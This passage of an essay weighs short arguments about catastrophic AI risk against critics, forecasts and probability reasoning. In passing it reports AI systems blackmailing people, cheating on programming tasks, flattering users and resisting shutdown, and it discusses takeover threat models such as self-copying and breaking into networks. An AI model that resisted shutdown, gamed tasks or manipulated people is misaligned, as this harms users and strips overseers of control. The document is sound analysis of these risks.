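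Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra is much better than its predecessors at many other tasks, so an AI system can evidently become far more capable without improving at this one. That is a problem for Good's argument, which assumes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would master machine design as it would any other intellectual activity.

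TASTE measures agreement with experts, though, and experts may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Companies could also partly make up for agents' poor judgement by having them try many ideas and keep whatever works. This is practical when trials are cheap and easy to score, as in the experiments on small models, but much less so when each trial means training a large model for weeks. There, a person who can recognize a bad idea in advance still saves a great deal of time and money.

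## How much weight a short argument deserves

Measurements like these come late. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only after it had happened, and nobody can safely run an experiment in which a machine more capable than people tries to take control. If people can get a reliable warning from a short verbal argument before such evidence exists, the argument deserves a good deal of weight, even if people often give such arguments too much.

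### Warnings before the evidence

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and disagreed. He soon reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it would sustain a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Nobody knew of such an element. Szilard patented the idea, arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret, and spent years on the wrong elements before chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938.

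Szilard's argument fit in a sentence, had no experiment behind it and was right. It was also useful, because he remembered that it depended on a condition and so knew what to look for. Rutherford's dismissal was just as short. He based it on the methods of 1933, and he was right that they used far more energy than they released. People retell the story because Szilard was right, so it can't show how often arguments like his succeed, but it does show that waiting for an experiment would have meant a five-year delay.

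Short arguments also have fewer places to go wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be 81% sure of a conclusion that needs two premises and only 35% sure of one that needs ten. But this favours arguments with few premises, and an argument with few words may still have many premises. Good's paragraph is brief partly because he left two premises unstated, the proportionality thesis and the absence of bottlenecks.

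Short arguments are also easier to check than numerical forecasts. A reader who doubts that a robot would disable its off switch knows which claim to dispute. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a saying from its author's home city that a skilled user of Excel can justify any decision. When the city considers a railway, supporters and opponents each bring a forecast of costs and passengers, and few citizens can find the faults in either. The essay mainly attacks stories and home-made models about AI, but its railway example is also a point in favour of short arguments.

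### A book and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known recent case of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades. They argue that training gives an AI system preferences that nobody chose or can foresee, just as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, and that a superintelligence would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing such preferences. They don't claim to know how it would do this, but they compare their position to that of a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

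The chess comparison is a good defence of short arguments, because it shows that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. We can predict that a strong chess program will beat a person without predicting its moves. But we can do this because the program has already beaten thousands of people and we know it is trying to win, whereas it is disputed whether an advanced AI would have goals that conflict with ours.

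Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book has almost no evidence for that premise. By their count, the chapter arguing that AIs would have dangerous preferences contains about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 about an invented company, but effectively no research. They have a large financial interest in the question because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Clara Collier, who does not run such a company, also writes in *More Was Possible* that the book has "premises that aren't fully explained".

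An online appendix to the book does list real misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as examples of what "alien drives" would produce. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human failings. Anthropic later traced the blackmail mostly to patterns in human writing, which supports their reply on that example. But a machine that blackmails people because characters in stories do so is still dangerous. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* pointed out that anyone who worries about humanlike motives is now making a different argument, which needs its own assessment.

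In their essay's title, Barnett and colleagues charge that no observation could count against the theory. Millions of people use AI systems every day and hardly ever catch one plotting, yet Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence because developers trained the systems to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone.

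Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in 2024, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, with an imaginary investment fund. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in, and the fund's spokesman calls it unscientific to predict anything else. Yudkowsky points out that the past payments are observations but the next payment is a forecast, and that any forecast needs a theory to connect the two. A fraudster would also have paid the early investors, to attract more. A claim also isn't likely to be true just because it is easy to refute. The claim that a coin always lands heads is easier to refute than the claim that it is fair, but that is no reason to think a coin found in the street always lands heads.

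This is correct, but it doesn't show how likely the fraud is. Yudkowsky says that to judge the fund, people have to consider which kinds of financial scheme are common. They can do this because they know of many frauds and many honest funds, but nobody has a comparable set of examples of superintelligent machines.

It can also be reasonable to treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a safe system behaves well in 99% of tests and a dangerous one in 95%. A good result is then only 1.04 times as likely from the safe system as from the dangerous one, while a bad result is 5 times as likely from the dangerous one. If the tests were independent, about 39 good results would cancel one bad one. Millions of pleasant conversations should therefore count for a lot, unless they are all nearly the same test. The main disagreement is over whether they are. Yudkowsky and Soares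 expect the important change in behaviour to come when a system could win, and nearly all the conversations so far took place when it couldn't.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time "before" an AI could take over the world from the time "after", and conclude that engineers get only one try. Barnett and colleagues answer that capability comes in degrees. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, they point out, but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, and developers to find and correct faults as they did with cars, aeroplanes and successive GPT models. Defenders of the book reply that however gradual the progress, there will still be a first system that could take over if it tried.

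Both points can be true. Practice with middling systems helps a great deal if their faults are the same ones that would make a stronger system dangerous. The comparison with cars is as much a short verbal argument as the one it answers, and it leaves out both this premise and the premise that no single failure will be too large to recover from.

### Is it likely, and should anyone prepare?

People often argue about the probability of a catastrophe when they disagree about what to do. The same strength of evidence can justify action in one setting and not in another, depending on which mistake would be worse. A hospital emergency department admits many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than admitting someone unnecessarily. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid imprisoning innocent ones.

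In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell uses this distinction to make what he calls an "ultra-minimal argument" for taking AI risk seriously. He argues that humanity will probably develop superintelligence eventually, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. He thinks a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. In his view, a 1% chance of facing such a technology within a decade is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open which precautions.

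One critic replied that the chance in an arbitrary decade is far below 1%, and that current language models are not on the way to superintelligence. The critic quoted Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell answered that this decade isn't arbitrary, since AI has just made progress that surprised nearly everyone. Lovelace could have been 99% sure that the field would soon meet an obstacle and still have given a 1% chance that it wouldn't.

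The exchange shows how little the minimal argument needs. It also shows what the argument can't do, which is easier to see in a formula. A precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *e* is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and each precaution on offer removes a tenth of the risk. One that costs 1 unit is worth taking if *p* is above 1%. One that costs 30 units is worth taking only if *p* is above 30%.

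The two readers in the earlier example both started at 10%. After meeting a persuasive argument, one correctly moved to 18%, while the other gave it too much weight and moved to 53%. Both should support the cheap precaution, so the second reader's error does no harm there. Only the second reader will mistakenly support the expensive one. Short arguments can therefore justify research, testing and emergency plans fairly easily, but the case for a worldwide halt to AI development, which MIRI wants, depends much more on getting the probability right.

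Chappell's 1% is also the chance of facing a dangerous technology, which is higher than the chance that the technology destroys humanity. If one such technology in ten would do so, *p* is 0.1%, and in this example even the less burdensome precaution isn't justified. He could fairly answer that extinction would be a loss of far more than 1,000 units. But if the loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any measure, including measures that contradict each other, so the argument works best when *p* is not tiny.

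The critic's better objection, about *e*, was that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, so most safety research achieves nothing. Chappell said he didn't know the research well enough to comment. Work on existing models has reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, so *e* is above zero for them, but nobody knows how much of the benefit will carry over to much more capable systems.

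*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues that drastic action on AI should require rigorous, replicated studies, and that money spent without such evidence could go to causes that have it. A commenter replied that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and that nobody gets "style points" for the quality of the evidence behind a bad one. The commenter accepted, though, that uncertain estimates should be heavily discounted. Under the formula, the two positions are closer than they sound, because both allow cheap precautions on weak evidence.

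### What splitting an argument does

Anyone estimating *p* will probably try to break the argument into parts. Doing so can raise or lower the estimate, even when the person's beliefs stay the same.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14% for the break and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

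In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their most famous example, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The added detail makes the story more convincing but less probable. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about an AI named Sable that escapes and takes over. The story can show readers that a route to disaster exists, but they should consider that particular route less probable than disaster in general.

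Splitting a possibility into alternatives also makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler described this effect in 1994 as part of support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more reasons to mind. They asked students to estimate the share of US deaths from various causes.

| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Sum of estimates when split into three | Actual share |
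|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Splitting made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. (Later experiments found that the effect can reverse when the listed examples are unusual.) So a person who lists five ways AI could cause a catastrophe will probably be more worried than someone who considers catastrophe as a whole. Listing five ways things could turn out well should reassure people as much as the first list worries them.

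Splitting an argument into *stages* that must all happen tends to do the opposite. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents that plan, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
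| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the answer as about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the product from about 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 0.1% to 40%. Some of the reviewers he asked put the answer far below 1%, while Soares, also a reviewer, put it above 75%.

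In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages tends to give answers that are too low. He cites Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Silver reached by listing six stages and giving Trump a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the betting markets' estimate was 74%. Yudkowsky explains that passing the early stages should have raised the odds for the later ones, because a candidate who survives that long must be stronger than expected. He adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone who hesitates to go above 80% for a stage can make almost any event look unlikely by adding stages.

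Carlsmith avoided the simplest version of the first mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. It is still hard to imagine how much one would have learned if those premises had turned out to be true. If misaligned agents were already causing enormous damage in pursuit of power, many safeguards would have failed, and a world where that had happened might also be bad at stopping the agents.

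Reluctance to give high probabilities can greatly lower an estimate that multiplies several stages. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out, about another five-stage estimate, that five stages at 90% give 59%, but five at 80% give only about a third. A cautious person who never goes above 80% for any stage can't reach a higher answer than that, however good the case is.

But calling the method a fallacy goes too far. One surprising nomination is weak evidence against a technique, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament used it all the time. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen bodies could one day be revived "absolutely ridiculous", and Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* After discussing the estimate with others, he had built a new version that dropped the steps he thought very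 likely to succeed.

The bias can also make survival look too unlikely. Suppose someone lists five things that have to go right for humanity to survive superintelligence and gives each an 80% chance. The probability of survival is then about a third. If the same person lists five things that have to go wrong for a catastrophe and gives each an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is also about a third. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to about 66%. Estimating both is a quick way to find out how much of an answer came from the choice of list.

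### Forecasters who argued for months

Perhaps people could agree on better numbers if they spent long enough explaining their reasoning to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between June and October 2022 in a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 experts on such threats and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win money for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

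The AI experts and superforecasters persuaded each other very little. At the end of their discussions, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, discussing and looking for the sources of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

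The two groups still disagreed after eight weeks of study, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain the gap. They also found few things they could observe by 2030 that either group thought would change its mind much. They agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and how quickly the world changes in general, which short arguments about goals and power don't address.

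Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been resolved. The institute reported in 2025 that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

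This is a good reason to distrust the sceptics' forecasts of how soon capable AI would arrive, which bears on Carlsmith's first premise. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would seek power or succeed in taking it. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was. A worried person who predicted the medal correctly could still be wrong about the other five premises.

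### Short arguments for staying calm

The sceptical slogans are also old enough to test. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one".

Swoboda and colleagues combine these into an argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints where it can intervene. People can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, and shut it down. Only one checkpoint has to work, which makes the argument stronger than it sounds. If there were five, each with an independent 50% chance of failing, all five would fail about 3% of the time.

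Not building a dangerous system and switching it off are not independent safeguards, because the competition that makes a company build one also makes it reluctant to switch it off. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading laboratory joined. That suggests companies won't follow the advice "don't build one", though the advice remains sound. By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of existential risk, but from people who misuse AI.

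Shutdown tests of the off switch gave mixed results. Several models resisted when their instructions were vague, but hardly ever when the instructions were clear and stated a priority. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any of the later checkpoints would hold against a superintelligence, because it could copy itself, break into military networks and manipulate people. But they infer most of this from defining superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything. Being better at hacking doesn't guarantee success against every defended network, so their reply is also missing a premise.

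François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a more detailed sceptical case in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that all intelligence is specialized for a particular environment, so "general" intelligence is a misleading idea. He also argued that no human had ever designed anything more intelligent than a human. Finally, he argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools for making more of them, yet it advances at a steady pace even though the number of scientists keeps growing.

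The first of these arguments is weaker now than when it was made, because a single language model can write programs, prove theorems and translate poetry. Its limits are not those of a narrow specialist. The comparison with science was better, because it drew attention to bottlenecks. But science lacks the feedback in the growth models, because discoveries don't produce new scientists.

There has been no explosion in the nine years since Chollet argued against one, but that is only weak evidence that he was right. Most people who expected an explosion didn't expect it by now, so its absence so far is about as likely on their view as on his. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, is more informative. A doubling is more acceleration than steady progress would allow, but far less than an explosion.

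Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* summarizes another common argument as the claim that because the situation is completely uncertain, "it’ll be fine". The post mainly criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen. Someone who really had no idea what AI would do couldn't put the probability of disaster near zero or near 100%. A sceptic who wants a low probability has to give a reason for it, such as a record of similar fears that didn't come true.

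### One chain or many considerations

The arguments on both sides all follow a single line of reasoning to its end. In a 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this "sequence thinking". Someone using it makes a best guess at each step, combines the guesses and accepts the result. Someone using "cluster thinking" looks at the decision from several points of view, notes what each recommends and limits the weight given to any uncertain one. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was good for generating ideas and exposing assumptions, but he preferred cluster thinking for final decisions.

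The case for limiting an argument's weight is that the reader may have misjudged it. Suppose an argument appears to have a likelihood ratio of 100, because a careful reader would find it convincing every time if its conclusion were true and only 1% of the time if it were false. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the reader can't judge arguments of this kind at all and would find half of them convincing whether or not their conclusions were true. The reader is then convinced 95% of the time if the conclusion is true and 5.9% of the time if it is false, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 16.

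Four independent considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together shift the odds as much as one argument with a ratio of 16. For AI risk, these might include what surveys of experts have found, how often trained models misbehave, how past warnings about new technology turned out and how governments usually respond to danger. Some would have ratios below 1. They would also overlap, as AI Impacts found with its ten arguments, so multiplying their ratios would count some evidence more than once.

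Karnofsky acknowledged that cluster thinking is hard for anyone else to check. A person can adjust the weights until the answer is comfortable, and they usually give a large weight to common sense, which is a poor guide when something really is new. The method does not always favour sceptics. Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI's predecessor in 2012, but by 2016 he had changed his mind and made AI risk a priority for the foundation he helped to run.

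### Checking a short argument

A reader can get most of the benefit of both methods from an hour with a pencil. Take the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power, so advanced AI will probably disempower humanity. It helps to begin by writing out the premises, including the ones that the sentence omits:

1. Developers will build AI agents that plan towards long-term goals.
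2. Power would help with most of those goals.
3. No other aim or trained limit will stop the agents from taking it.
4. They will be able to take it from everyone else.

The next step is to find the premise the conclusion depends on most. Few people dispute the second premise, which the chess robot and the theorems mainly support. Thorstad objects to the third, and if it is false, the others don't lead to a catastrophe. When the premises have probabilities, a reader can see which matters most by setting each to 100% in turn. In Carlsmith's table, certainty that losing all power would be catastrophic raises the final probability only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while certainty that aligned agents are much harder to build raises it to 13%.

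Two premises may also depend on the same idea. Thorstad notes that the leading arguments for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises both rely on instrumental convergence. If that idea turned out to be weak, and the probabilities of the two premises fell from 40% and 65% to 20% and 30%, the overall probability would drop to 1.2%.

Then the reader needs a test whose result the two sides predict differently, since a result they both expect would not change the reader's estimate. Developers could give agents tasks that last hours, days and weeks, state the limits plainly, give those limits priority, and measure how often agents break them to get more money, access or computing power. Suppose this rate is 60% likely to rise with task length if the third premise is true, and 20% likely if it is false. A reader who gives the premise a 10% chance should raise that to 25% if the rate rises and lower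 it to about 5% if it doesn't.

Finally, the reader should write down a forecast before the result is known. A simple way to score it later is the Brier score,

score = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. On the mathematics medal, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95, one of 8.6% scores 0.84, and one of 50% scores 0.25. A single question can't show who reasons better, since a good forecaster is sometimes unlucky, but several dozen can start to.

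The forecast needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. "AI will try to take power" and "AI will stay under control" both lack these. A usable forecast would be that, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator will report that a publicly released model broke a clearly stated, top-priority limit in more than 1% of tasks lasting a week or longer.
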